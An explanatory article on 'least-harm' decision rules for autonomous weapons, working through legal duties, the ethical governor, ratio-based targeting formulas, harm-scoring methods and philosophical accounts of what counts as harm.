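# Least-harm rules for autonomous weapons and the problem of comparing harms between people

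## What a least-harm rule is and why its wording matters

A least-harm rule is a decision rule for weapons that select their own targets. The weapon compares its available actions, usually including holding fire, and takes the one that does the least harm to the fewest people. The idea draws on the law of war, which requires attackers to spare civilians where they can, and on the part of ethics and economics that ranks choices by their effects on people's welfare. Supporters hope such a rule could make armed machines more careful than frightened or tired soldiers. Critics doubt that anyone can turn the harms of war into numbers, or object to a machine comparing them at all. Four reasonable readings of "the least harm to the fewest people" can lead to four different actions in the same situation, though people on both sides often discuss the rule as if its meaning were plain.

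### Weapons that select their own targets

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, describes how these weapons work. After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors register heat, shape, movement or radar signals, and it applies force when the readings match a stored "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The definition covers technology as crude as landmines, and also some of the close-in guns that shoot down incoming missiles. It excludes drones that only steer themselves or lock on to a target that a person has already chosen. The ICRC treats software that only advises a human decision-maker as a separate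 subject.

Human operators and onboard software can each make part of the targeting decision in a single flight. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. According to a New York Times investigation summarised by Outlook India (2026), human operators directed the drone towards the station, and its onboard software then appears to have picked the exact target, probably the propane tanks. The evidence comes from recovered wreckage and from Ukrainian commanders and specialists. Russia has not publicly confirmed this account.

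In September 2026 the 128 states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting particular kinds of arms, agreed on the basic elements of a definition, as the Italian Foreign Ministry (2026) announced. The wording that InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports is close to the ICRC's: one or more weapons, working together, that can find, select and engage a target without human intervention. The ICRC had already called the draft version workable in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) and had urged states not to narrow it. (In November the same states gave themselves two more years to draw up an instrument, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, as Anews reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).)

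Two details of the September text affect which weapons a least-harm rule might govern. According to the UN's transcript of the *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair of the talks told delegates that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. He also explained an exclusion for weapons sent against a specific target or group of targets. If the people planning the attack have singled out a particular enemy formation, the exclusion can apply. If they have named only a category, and the system identifies which objects belong to it, the weapon counts as autonomous. Ireland objected that the exclusion leaves a loophole, because an operator's judgement about a target becomes more outdated the longer the weapon stays in the air. Several other delegations shared this concern.

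All these definitions describe weapons whose users may lack some knowledge of the strike. Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023) point out in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* that the people who configure and deploy an autonomous weapon may not know the exact target, place, time or circumstances of the strike. So if the harm of a particular strike is to be weighed, either a person must do it beforehand for every strike that might happen, or the machine must do some of it at the time. A least-harm rule is a proposal for how the machine should weigh harm.

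### Three legal duties

The law of war already regulates harm to civilians, mainly through three duties whose standard wording comes from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions.

Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objects, never civilians as such. It also protects fighters who are wounded, sick or surrendering.

The proportionality rule forbids an attack on a military target if the expected incidental harm is excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage the attacker anticipates. Incidental harm means death or injury to civilians, or damage to civilian objects, as a side effect of the attack. An attack can kill civilians and still be lawful under this test.

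Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to avoid incidental harm, or at least to minimise it. They include checking that the target is military, choosing weapons and tactics with civilians in mind, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. A speaker at a 2021 roundtable of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL) counted seven components. One of them is very close to a least-harm rule. When several military targets would yield a similar advantage, the attacker must choose the one whose destruction causes the least collateral damage.

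Describing a least-harm rule as "following the law" can obscure the differences between these duties. Distinction restricts which targets may be attacked. Proportionality limits how much harm is allowed, and the limit depends on the gain. Only precautions require an attacker to minimise harm. The *Tallinn Manual*, an expert restatement of the law on cyber warfare, stresses that an attacker must take steps to reduce civilian harm whether or not the expected harm would be excessive. This duty covers only feasible steps, and the ICRC's online casebook describes the meaning of "feasible" as controversial in many cases, since the importance and urgency of destroying the target can affect it. A machine that minimised harm perfectly could therefore still break the law by attacking the wrong kind of target, or by choosing the least harmful of several strikes that were all excessive.

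The duties also bind people. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft that the UN expert group provisionally settled on in December 2025, places obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". The ICRC concludes that commanders must judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and period in which it is active, would be lawful. It adds that the legal definitions of a combatant and a military objective "resist being entirely reduced to a quantitative formula". Bruun and colleagues also report a more permissive view. States seem to agree that people may use autonomous functions to support, and partly carry out, the judgements these duties require, but they dispute how far that permission extends. On either view, a commander who activates a weapon with a least-harm rule needs to know what the rule will count as harm.

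### The rule as a minimisation

In its simplest mathematical form the rule looks like this. Let *A* be the set of available actions. For each action *a*, several outcomes *s* may follow, each with a probability *p*(*s* | *a*). In each outcome person *i* suffers a harm *hᵢ*(*a*, *s*), which may be zero. A function *F* combines the harms to all *n* people into one number. The score of an action is then

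*H*(*a*) = Σₛ *p*(*s* | *a*) × *F*(*h*₁(*a*, *s*), …, *hₙ*(*a*, *s*))

and the rule picks the action in *A* with the lowest *H*(*a*). If *F* simply adds up the personal harms, *H* is the expected harm: the sum of possible harms, each multiplied by its probability. A more cautious designer could replace the probability-weighted sum with the largest value that *F* takes in any possible outcome, and so minimise the worst case.

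A working weapon would need more than the formula. The whole procedure has six parts:

1. List the actions. Somebody has to settle what counts as an option: firing now, waiting, using a smaller charge, holding fire. An option that is missing from the list cannot win, however harmless it would have been.
2. Predict the outcomes of each action, with their probabilities.
3. Score the harm to each person in each outcome. This includes deciding whether a person has suffered harm at all, and how bad a lost leg is next to a death.
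4. Combine the scores, first across people and then across outcomes.
5. Compare the result with the military gain.
6. Act, or hold fire.

Researchers have proposed several algorithms made from some or all of these parts. A rule that counts only the harm the weapon itself does needs the comparison with gain. Without it, any strike that carries the slightest risk to a civilian scores worse than holding fire, which scores zero, so the weapon would never fire near civilians, an outcome some critics might accept. A designer can avoid this by comparing only actions that achieve roughly the same military result, as the law of precautions does, or by letting the weapon fire whenever the harm stays under a ceiling tied to the gain, as in proportionality. A designer can also count the harm that follows from not firing, which changes what "harm" means.

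### The crossing example

An invented case, the crossing example, shows the differences. An autonomous weapon monitoring a road has correctly matched a vehicle to its target profile. The vehicle carries two enemy fighters and is heading for a town. The weapon has four options.

- Option A is to strike now. This kills one civilian bystander for certain.
- Option B is to strike later, at a bridge. There is a 10% chance that this kills eight civilians; otherwise it kills none.
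- Option C is to use a smaller charge. It kills nobody but permanently injures six civilians.
- Option D is to hold fire. There is then a 30% chance that the fighters kill five townspeople; otherwise nobody comes to harm.

Options A, B and C stop the vehicle. The fighters die in A and B and survive in C and D, but for now we count only civilians. We also assume that the weapon has exact figures for all of this, which no real weapon would have.

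Here are the scores under four readings of "least harm". The expected figures are 0.8 (10% of eight) and 1.5 (30% of five).

| Option | Most people harmed in any outcome | Expected number of people harmed | Expected deaths | Expected number harmed by the weapon's own act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: strike now | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: strike at the bridge | 8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C: smaller charge | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
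| D: hold fire | 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Lowest score | A | B | C | D |

The facts, the weapon's view of the road and its predictions are the same in every column. A programmer who had written "minimise harm" in the specification could defend any of the four results.

Each rule has something in its favor. A designer who distrusts the probabilities has reason to look at the worst case, since a risk hurriedly estimated at 10% may really be 40%. But this rule ignores likelihood altogether, so the weapon would still kill the bystander if the danger at the bridge were one in a million. Counting the expected number of people harmed uses the probabilities and, if they are accurate, tends to keep the total number of victims down over many similar strikes. However, it counts an injury and a death equally. Counting expected deaths reflects the view that death is different in kind from other harms, but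 it ignores injuries completely, so it would select option C whether six people were maimed or sixty.

Option D causes the least harm only if the rule counts harm from the weapon's own acts and ignores what the fighters do afterwards. Many people think killing is worse than failing to prevent a killing, and the treaty wording on proportionality and precautions likewise counts as harm only what the attack itself is expected to cause. But under this reading, the weapon would hold fire even if the fighters were certain to kill everyone in the town. Whether holding fire counts as harming the townspeople depends on the baseline, which is the situation with which the outcome is compared.

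### "Least harm" and "fewest people"

Part of the problem is the phrase "the least harm to the fewest people." Like the old slogan "the greatest good of the greatest number," it requires the chooser to optimize two quantities at once, which is possible only when one action is best on both.

In the crossing example, no option is lowest on both counts if "fewest people" is measured by the expected number of people harmed and "least harm" is roughly measured by expected deaths. Option B scores 0.8 on both, which beats A (1 on both) and D (1.5 on both), so the phrase rules out A and D on these measures. Option C scores 6 on people and 0 on deaths. The phrase doesn't settle the choice between B and C, because B harms fewer people and C harms people less severely.

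One remedy is a strict order of priority, in which the weapon uses the second criterion only to break ties on the first. If the number of people comes first, the weapon chooses B; if deaths come first, it chooses C. Strict orders are easy to program but give bad results in extreme cases. Suppose a further option would stop the vehicle and was certain to bruise one civilian but do no other harm. A weapon that put numbers first would reject it in favour of the bridge, because 0.8 people is fewer than one, even though the 0.8 represents a real chance of eight deaths. Ties in such figures will be rare, so the second criterion would hardly ever be used.

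The other remedy is an exchange rate, which counts one permanent injury as a fraction *w* of a death. Option C then scores 6*w* and option B scores 0.8, so C does less harm when *w* is below 0.8 ÷ 6, or about 0.13. The weapon should therefore use the smaller charge if a death is worse than seven and a half permanent injuries, and wait for the bridge if it is not. An exchange rate makes "harm" a single total that already reflects the number of victims, since each further victim adds to it. The words "fewest people" are then redundant unless the designer gives them another use, such as breaking ties between equal totals. As a tie-breaker, they would favour concentrating the harm on one person over spreading it among several, though many people would prefer the opposite.

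Treaty law does not supply the missing rate, such as how many injuries equal a death. The rules on proportionality and precautions list loss of civilian life, injury to civilians and damage to civilian objects, and the proportionality rule adds "or a combination thereof". A commander choosing between the bridge and the smaller charge can decide without naming a figure. A programmer has less freedom, because any code that chooses between B and C by their harms contains either an order of priority or a rate, even if nobody on the project discussed it.

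## Algorithms proposed for weapons

Researchers have published several procedures that an armed machine might use to choose between attacks, two of them in enough detail to work through by hand. The ethical governor, from 2009, gives priority to prohibitions, then to the mission's orders, and then to finding the attack with the least "carnage". A framework that researchers in Amsterdam and The Hague published in 2022 and 2023 uses a ratio of civilian harm to military advantage. Both designs include a step meant to minimise harm, but that step can pass over the least harmful attack.

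### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan of the Georgia Institute of Technology designed the ethical governor with funding from the US Army Research Office. They named it after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines within set limits. The governor is separate software between the part of a robot that proposes actions and the part that carries them out. When the robot proposes an attack, the governor allows it, changes how the robot will carry it out, or blocks it and notifies the operator.

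Its rules are logical conditions. One prohibition, for instance, applies when the robot has identified a target close to a cultural landmark. A long-term store holds prohibitions from the law of war, and changing them requires two-key permission. A short-term store holds the rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may use force on a particular mission. These orders can add further prohibitions and create obligations, such as engaging enemy convoys.

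The governor applies its tests in this order:

1. Identification. The robot must have classed the target as an enemy with enough certainty to pass the mission's threshold.
2. Prohibitions. A single true prohibition blocks the attack.
3. Obligation. At least one obligation must be true. Otherwise the robot does not fire, even if nothing forbids it.
4. Carnage. The governor looks for a weapon and a release position that will destroy the target with a tolerable amount of carnage.

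The third test is stricter than the law, which permits soldiers to attack a lawful target but does not require them to. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan argued in a companion report, *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, that permission alone is not enough reason for a machine to kill. They wanted the operator to read every obligation before the mission and accept each one with a checkbox, so that responsibility for the killing would be easier to trace. Only a human could override a prohibition, and would have to accept responsibility for doing so.

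All of this depends on the first test. The designers wrote that their research had a major assumption, accurate target identification with a reliable measure of certainty. They left the problem of achieving this in combat to others.

### The search for the least carnage

The fourth test is the part of the governor that most resembles a least-harm rule. The program starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. It considers every position from which the aircraft could release that weapon and still destroy the target, discards those that would break a prohibition, and keeps the one with the least carnage. Then it checks whether a target of this importance justifies that much carnage. If so, the aircraft attacks. If not, the program repeats the search with a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes, the aircraft does not attack.

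The designers called the target's importance its "military necessity" and graded it from 1 to 5. For each grade they set the most collateral damage that the governor will tolerate:

| Military necessity | Most collateral damage tolerated |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

The paper describes the table's entries as purely hypothetical. Grades 3 and 4 allow the same damage, and grade 5 has no limit. The design also lacks figures for the boundary between low and medium damage, so the table cannot be used to decide a real case until someone supplies them.

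The weapon figures are hypothetical too. Against a small convoy, a GBU-12 guided bomb has a 90% chance of success and endangers non-combatants within 2,000 feet. A Hellfire missile has a 20% chance of success and a danger radius of 20 feet. A chain gun has a 2% chance and a radius of one foot.

Because the search stops at the first acceptable weapon, the program minimises carnage over release positions but not over weapons. With figures like these, if the table tolerates one civilian death, the program will choose a bomb that kills one civilian over a missile that would kill none. The designers aimed to make the destruction of the target as likely as possible while keeping collateral damage as small as possible, which is the same double optimisation that makes "the least harm to the fewest people" ambiguous. Their algorithm resolves the ambiguity by putting effectiveness first. One argument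 for this order is that a missile that usually fails may need several attempts, each of which endangers civilians, but the program does not calculate that danger.

### The cemetery and the convoy

The team tested the governor in a simulator called MissionLab, where an unmanned aircraft hunted enemy forces inside permitted zones. The control software proposed an attack on every enemy it identified, so that the test would include attacks for the governor to stop.

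In one test, the aircraft found enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. The program counted the cemetery as a cultural landmark, so the prohibition applied, and the governor blocked the attack without calculating how many civilians it might kill.

In another scenario, the aircraft found a convoy with a hospital to the west, a heavily populated block of flats to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition ruled out attacking the convoy, and the mission's orders required the aircraft to engage convoys, so the program looked for a place to release a GBU-12. It rejected positions that would damage the hospital, because a prohibition forbade this, and positions that would damage the flats, because the convoy was not important enough to justify that much damage. It then found a position that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and it approved the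 attack.

The aircraft was also carrying Hellfire missiles. A Hellfire has a danger radius of 20 feet, so it might well have spared the taxi, but it would have been much less likely to destroy the convoy. The algorithm as printed would not have evaluated a Hellfire, because the bomb had already passed its test.

These demonstrations show that the program applies its rules in the intended order. They are weak evidence about anything else, because the designers invented the weapon figures, supplied the map and assumed that targets had been correctly identified.

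### What "carnage" adds up

The program estimates structural damage and the numbers of civilian, enemy and friendly casualties. It combines these estimates in a way its designers call utilitarian, but they don't specify how much weight each one gets. Suppose releasing the weapon from one position would kill two people and damage nothing, while releasing it from another would kill one person and destroy an empty school. The program cannot rank the two positions until someone decides how much weight to give the school relative to a life.

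Counting enemy casualties as harm raises a different problem. Killing enemy soldiers is often the purpose of the attack, yet a program that adds their deaths to the carnage will favour positions that leave more of them alive, as long as the target still counts as destroyed. Some people would welcome that result. The convoy test, however, compared positions only by expected civilian casualties. The paper therefore uses two measures of harm, which could lead to different attacks.

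In the crossing example, the result depends on how many deaths the table allows and whether injuries count as carnage, both of which are left open. Suppose options A and B are two release positions for the full charge, option C is a less effective weapon, no prohibition applies, and the mission's orders require an attack. The search starts with the full charge and selects the bridge, where the expected deaths are 0.8, compared with 1 for striking now. If the table allows 0.8 deaths for this vehicle, the weapon waits for the bridge (B), and the smaller charge is never evaluated. If the table allows no deaths, the search moves on to the smaller charge. The weapon then uses it (C) if only deaths count as carnage, and holds fire (D) if the six injuries count as well. The danger to the townspeople affects none of these results, because the governor scores only attacks, not the decision to hold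 fire.

### Dividing harm by advantage

In *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers (2022) based a hypothetical system on the legal duties and the stages by which NATO commanders select targets and weapons. They took no position on whether anyone could build it. The system lists the possible attacks, predicts the results of each and their probabilities, and scores each attack on expected incidental harm (*IH*) and expected military advantage (*MA*). A learned model may produce the scores, but explicit rules must apply the legal tests, so that people can check the reasoning afterwards.

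Three formulas do most of the legal work. For any two attacks *x* and *y*:

1. If *MAₓ* ≈ *MAᵧ* and *IHₓ* < *IHᵧ*, choose *x*. Among targets of similar advantage, the system takes the one with the lower harm.
2. Attack *x* is lawful only if *IHₓ* ÷ *MAₓ* ≤ *p*. The threshold *p* marks the point at which harm becomes excessive.
3. Choose the attack with the lowest *IH* ÷ *MA*.

The first formula expresses one part of the duty of precautions, and the second expresses proportionality. Kwik and colleagues present the third as the duty to minimise incidental harm, but it minimises the ratio of harm to advantage. Suppose one attack has a harm of 1 and an advantage of 2, a ratio of 0.5, and another has a harm of 4 and an advantage of 10, a ratio of 0.4. The formula selects the second attack, even though it does four times as much harm.

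When all the attacks bring the same advantage, ranking them by the ratio of harm to advantage gives the same order as ranking them by total harm, and the first formula already covers that case. When advantages differ, the third formula allows extra harm if it comes with enough extra advantage. Scale has no effect, so an attack with a harm of 400 and an advantage of 1,000 has the same ratio as one with a harm of 4 and an advantage of 10. The proportionality formula does not cap total harm either, because it limits the same ratio.

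Kwik and colleagues had a legal reason for using a ratio. The law requires only feasible precautions, and they read this as allowing a commander to reject a precaution that gives up too much military advantage. A ratio is one way to express that trade-off, but it doesn't show whether the smaller attack would have been enough for the mission. A commander who could achieve the objective with a harm of 1 would struggle to call a harm of 4 minimal. A designer could instead set the least advantage the mission needs and choose the least harmful attack that provides it. If the mission needs an advantage of 2, this rule selects the attack with a harm of 1, but if it needs 5, only the attack with a harm of 4 qualifies.

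The crossing example gives the same kind of result if we invent scores that count a permanent injury as a tenth of a death and give option C less advantage than A and B because the fighters survive.

| Option | Harm | Advantage | Harm ÷ advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: strike now | 1 | 10 | 0.10 |
| B: strike at the bridge | 0.8 | 10 | 0.08 |
| C: smaller charge | 0.6 | 6 | 0.10 |

Option C does the least harm, but the third formula selects B because it has the lowest ratio. B carries a 10% chance of eight deaths and would kill two fighters whom the smaller charge would have stopped. The formula would select C if C's advantage were above 7.5. The choice therefore depends on how much less advantage is assigned to stopping the fighters than to killing them, which has nothing to do with the civilians. The table does not include holding fire because the framework compares only attacks. The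 weapon holds fire when no attack passes.

### Gaps between the formulas

The framework also discards attacks that use weapons forbidden by treaty or that fall short of the commander's goals. Each attack must pass every test separately, which can rule out every attack. For example, the commander might require an advantage of at least 5. One attack has a harm of 0.1 and an advantage of 1, for a ratio of 0.1. Another has a harm of 2 and an advantage of 10, for a ratio of 0.2. The first fails the commander's test, and the second fails the third formula because the first has a lower ratio. The weapon holds fire, even though the second attack may be well within the proportionality threshold. Applying the commander's test before comparing ratios would solve this.

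Finally, the system ranks the remaining attacks by military advantage, on the assumption that commanders will want the most useful of the lawful options. If the programmer applies the third formula literally, only one attack normally remains, so the ranking matters only when ratios tie. Without the third formula, the ranking would matter much more often, but harm to civilians would then rule out some attacks without affecting the choice among the rest.

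Formulas 2 and 3 also go wrong when the expected advantage is negative, meaning that the attack would leave the attacker worse off. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) describes a simulation in which a human and an AI system assessed proportionality together. The team's balance of harm and advantage was lawful at first. When uncertainty about the environment became high, the expected advantage fell well below zero while the expected collateral damage stayed high, partly because the model tied advantage to the authority delegated to the AI. Dividing a harm of 4 by an advantage of −2 gives −2, which is lower than any positive ratio. The formulas would thus permit an attack that harmed civilians and left the attacker worse off, and would rank it above attacks with a positive ratio. The formulas for the legal tests would not rule out such an attack, though the commander's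 minimum normally would.

### The 2023 version

*Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) rewrites all three formulas, replacing harm with a score for civilian welfare, *Civ*, that is inversely proportional to harm. The third formula now selects the attack with the highest product *MA* × *Civ*. If *Civ* is 1 divided by harm, the attack with a harm of 1 and an advantage of 2 scores 2 × 1 = 2, and the attack with a harm of 4 and an advantage of 10 scores 10 × 0.25 = 2.5, so the formula still selects the more harmful attack. The change is only in notation, since the paper describes this step as choosing the highest feasible ratio of advantage to harm.

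The new notation does make a difference when outcomes are uncertain, because the system averages *Civ*, which is 1 divided by harm, over the possible outcomes. For example, two attacks might have the same advantage but different harms. The first causes a harm of exactly 1, so its *Civ* is 1. The second has equal chances of causing a harm of 0.5 or 10, so its *Civ* is either 2 or 0.1, and the average is 1.05. The formula therefore ranks the second attack higher, although its expected harm is 5.25. *Civ* is also undefined when harm is zero, which is the best outcome. A different scale for *Civ* would avoid both problems, but the product would then no longer match the ratio.

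The printed proportionality formula appears to contain a mistake. An attack passes if *MA* (military advantage) ≤ *p* × *Civ* (civilian harm). With *p* set at 5, an attack with a harm of 1 passes if its advantage is 2 but fails if its advantage is 10, so a greater military advantage makes the same harm less acceptable. The paper's description of the test suggests the opposite.

The article also changes "similar" advantage in the first formula to equal advantage. Two attacks will seldom receive exactly the same score on a fine scale, so the test would rarely apply, whereas the law applies it to roughly similar targets. The 2022 wording is closer to the law, but it leaves a programmer to decide how similar the advantages must be.

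### Where the scores would come from

Zurek and colleagues wrote that the main difficulty is scoring the results of an attack, rather than the tests that use the scores. They suggested two scoring methods. An expert could write a formula that calculates a score from the weapon, the number of people present and the objects nearby. Alternatively, human annotators could read descriptions of possible results and score each one separately for military advantage and civilian welfare. A regression model, which learns to predict numbers from examples, would then score results that no annotator had seen.

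They expected annotators to agree on some cases, writing that every commander would accept that five civilian deaths are better than ten. It is less clear whether the death of a health worker is worse than that of a farmer, or whether destroying a museum full of art is worse than destroying a hotel with civilians inside. The legal test is whether a reasonable commander could have made the decision, which allows more than one answer, but a regression model returns a single number. If half the annotators score a result at 2 and the other half at 10, a model trained in the usual way will predict a score near 6, which no annotator gave.

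Because the legal tests are explicit, an investigator could confirm that the system divided a harm score of 4 by 10 and compared the result with the threshold, and still not know why the harm was scored 4. The formulas also do not settle whether military advantage can be scored at all. HCSS (2025), a think tank in The Hague, warned that software that supports targeting may reduce proportionality assessments to numerical calculation and push human judgement aside. Zurek and colleagues also described a version in which a commander does the scoring and the machine only applies the tests. Where the machine does both, they counted the annotators' labels as indirect human influence, but left open whether this amounts to human control.

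The group's *Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law* (2022) presents a weighting model for comparing harm with advantage, and its *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022) reports a formal model and an experimental verification of the control system. Neither paper settles where the scores should come from, and the 2023 article still lists experiments on obtaining the scoring function as future work. The group made no claims about any physical weapon, though Kwik and colleagues noted that armed forces might be developing comparable systems in secret.

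### Successors and tests

The governor has influenced more work outside weapons than on them. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) traces a line from Arkin's design to "consequence engines", which simulate the results of a robot's possible actions before it moves, and then to methods for mathematically proving properties of such programs. It also proposes keeping a running total of a machine's departures from acceptable behaviour, whereas the governor evaluates each action separately. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) applies the idea to robot arms, combining a learned estimate of risk with explicit rules.

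For weapons, much of the recent work concerns measurement. In December 2024, DARPA (2024), the US military's research agency, announced seven contracts under a programme called ASIMOV. The programme aims to measure how ethically difficult a mission is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to perform it. DARPA stated that the programme would not design algorithms for autonomous systems. Its manager, T. J. Klausutis, said nobody knew whether such measurement was possible. DARPA also funded *REBAR* (2026), a benchmark for the ethical readiness of autonomous systems.

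Arkin has moved in the same direction. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a DARPA-funded paper by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, proposes a scale for rating planned uses of a weapon. It reuses the test case of the convoy, hospital, flats and taxi, this time with many simulated variations. On the scale, 0 means that the planned use is illegal and 1 means that it meets the legal minimum, as judged by a military lawyer. Higher numbers record percentage improvements over that minimum, and letters record ethical qualities that go beyond the law. The letter A stands for deliberately reducing civilian casualties as far as possible, which was a compulsory step in the governor. Arkin and colleagues treat this as going beyond the law, but the duty of precautions already requires attackers to minimise harm where feasible, so it is unclear how much of that effort the number should record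 and how much the letter should.

Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, tried to calculate the missing exchange rates by deriving weights from simulation data. They reasoned that a measure that hardly varies is little help in telling options apart, so if casualties stay high in every scenario, they should count for less. This makes some sense as a way to separate options, but it cannot establish how bad a death is. Their simplest formula also fails to follow this reasoning. It gives the most weight to a measure whose variance is the same for every option, however small that variance is, so casualties could receive the largest weight even if they barely changed anywhere.

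The three methods were compared by ranking two scenarios in which a commander might use an autonomous weapon. The first scenario averaged 15 for force protection, which stood in for military advantage, and 4 for proportionality. The second averaged 8 for force protection and 10 for proportionality.

| Source of the weights | Weight on force protection | Weight on proportionality | First scenario | Second scenario |
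|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the variance | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Gap between the data and an expert's estimates | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |
| Difference between the measures | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.5 | 9.0 |

The method that includes an expert's estimates reverses the ranking. Its formula gives more weight to whichever measure departs further from those estimates, so the 93% weight on proportionality reflects the expert's disagreement with the simulator. The expert did not choose that weight, although Akay and colleagues took the reversal as a sign that human judgement matters. They designed the method for testing, but added that an autonomous system could use it to set its own weights and decide whether to fire.

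*A Combat Scenario-Based Model for Quantifying Ethical Decision‑Making in Military AI* (2025) combines national ethical principles, the law of war and tactical conditions into one weighted score. It simulates 38 air-combat scenarios and recommends a human decision in 11 of them because their scores changed so much with the tactical conditions. It describes six others as stable enough for autonomous decisions with little human involvement, including a limited airstrike in a populated area. Stability here means that the score barely changes when the inputs do, so a stable score can still be badly chosen.

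Researchers have also begun to test language models, the technology behind chatbots, on targeting law. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tests them in simulated targeting decisions and assesses the legal and moral risks of their choices. One sample question in *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a multiple-choice benchmark, describes an attack that will probably cause 15 civilian casualties and bring a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer combines the proportionality rule with the duty of precautions, so a model can choose it without deciding whether 15 casualties would be excessive.

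## Deciding whether an action harms someone

Before a weapon can apply a least-harm rule, it needs a way to determine whether an action would harm anyone. The algorithms proposed for weapons largely skip this step. They predict and count an attack's casualties without settling whether holding fire can harm the people it leaves in danger. Philosophers have long disagreed about what it takes to harm someone, and in 2022 two teams of computer scientists published competing mathematical definitions meant for machines. Each definition compares what happens to a person with a baseline, and in the crossing example, changing the baseline alone can change the weapon's choice.

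### Worse off than otherwise

According to the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms a person if she would have been better off had it not occurred. The size of the harm is the difference between how well off she is and how well off she would have been. Intentions don't matter, so a falling boulder can harm someone in the same sense as a bullet. The account gives sensible answers in ordinary cases. For example, the bystander in option A would have lived if the weapon had not fired, so striking now harms him.

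The comparative account gives strange answers when a second attacker would have done the same thing. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a military drone near two camps, one of civilian refugees and one of rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. The drone bombs the refugees by mistake. If it had not, the rebels would have killed them. The refugees are therefore no worse off than they would otherwise have been, so the account implies that the drone did not harm them. Philosophers call this pre-emption, because one cause takes effect before another can.

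The problem can also arise with a single attacker. In a case that Johansson and Risberg discuss in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes. He could have left Batman alone, but if he had not sprayed one eye, he would have sprayed both. The account again implies that he does not harm Batman. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, defends the account by pointing out that it describes only overall harm, and that an action can harm someone in one respect without making him worse off overall. Johansson and Risberg reject this kind of defence, arguing that Batman would not have been better off in any respect with gas in both eyes.

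The account counts some failures to help as harms, though many people would not. The philosopher Ben Bradley imagined that Batman buys golf clubs to give to Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account seems to imply that Batman harmed him. Hanna accepts this. He argues that if the Joker harms Robin by preventing the gift, Batman also harms Robin by changing his mind, since the effect is the same. He adds that the harm is small and that Batman may have good reasons for it. Preventing a benefit can also be a grave harm, as when a thief steals medicine on its way to a dying patient. In a 2018 article also titled *Harm*, De Villiers-Botha argues that Hanna's defence fails and that pre-emption and failures to help are problems for the account for the same underlying reason.

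Hanna doesn't think every failure to help is a harm, because whether it is one depends on what would have happened otherwise. If Batman considers giving Robin the Batmobile and decides against it, the nearest alternative may be that he never thought of it, in which case Robin would have been no better off. This reply is harder to make for a weapon with a fixed list of options. In the crossing example, all three alternatives to holding fire would have stopped the vehicle, so on the comparative account holding fire harms the townspeople whenever the fighters go on to kill them.

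### Other baselines

Comparing a person's condition before and after an action avoids guessing what would have happened without it. Johansson and Risberg give a counterexample to this test in which a mother drugs her son, who is recovering from a long illness, so that some of his symptoms become permanent. He ends up as well off as he was before, yet she has plainly harmed him. A strike that cut off a wounded civilian's route to hospital could count as harmless under the same test. In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh keeps the comparison over time but separates whether someone has suffered a harm from who or what harmed them. She also counts ill-being, such as pain, as a harm whatever the person's earlier condition.

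Daniel Immerman proposed that an action harms someone if it leaves her worse off than if the agent had done nothing, a baseline that would suit a weapon well. This gets the tear gas case right, since Batman would have been fine if the Joker had done nothing. But *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, a reply to Immerman, argues that the account fails when an agent does several things at once. Suppose a weapon fires on a building while broadcasting a warning. Doing nothing would remove both the shot and the warning, so the comparison mixes the harm of one with the benefit of the other.

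Alastair Norcross went further and concluded that an act is harmful only relative to an alternative that the conversational context supplies. Eggleston defends the standard comparative account against him in *Some Acts Really Harm*. Thieme's *The question-centered account of harm and benefit* revises the account so that only alternatives relevant to the question at hand affect the verdict. This may be enough for a person judging a single case, but a programmer has to decide in advance which alternatives are relevant in situations nobody has seen yet.

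### Bradley's argument for abandoning the concept

Bradley concluded in 2012 that moral theory should replace the concept of harm, which he called "a Frankensteinian jumble", with more coherent concepts. He argued that a good account of harm has to fit clear cases and explain what all harms have in common. He thought pre-emption and failures to help were very serious problems for the comparative account, and he found its rivals no better. He also suspected that judgments about cases were unreliable evidence, because people are more likely to call an act harmful when they think it wrong. He objected to using the word "harm" to state our reasons to avoid hurting people, but did not deny that we have such reasons.

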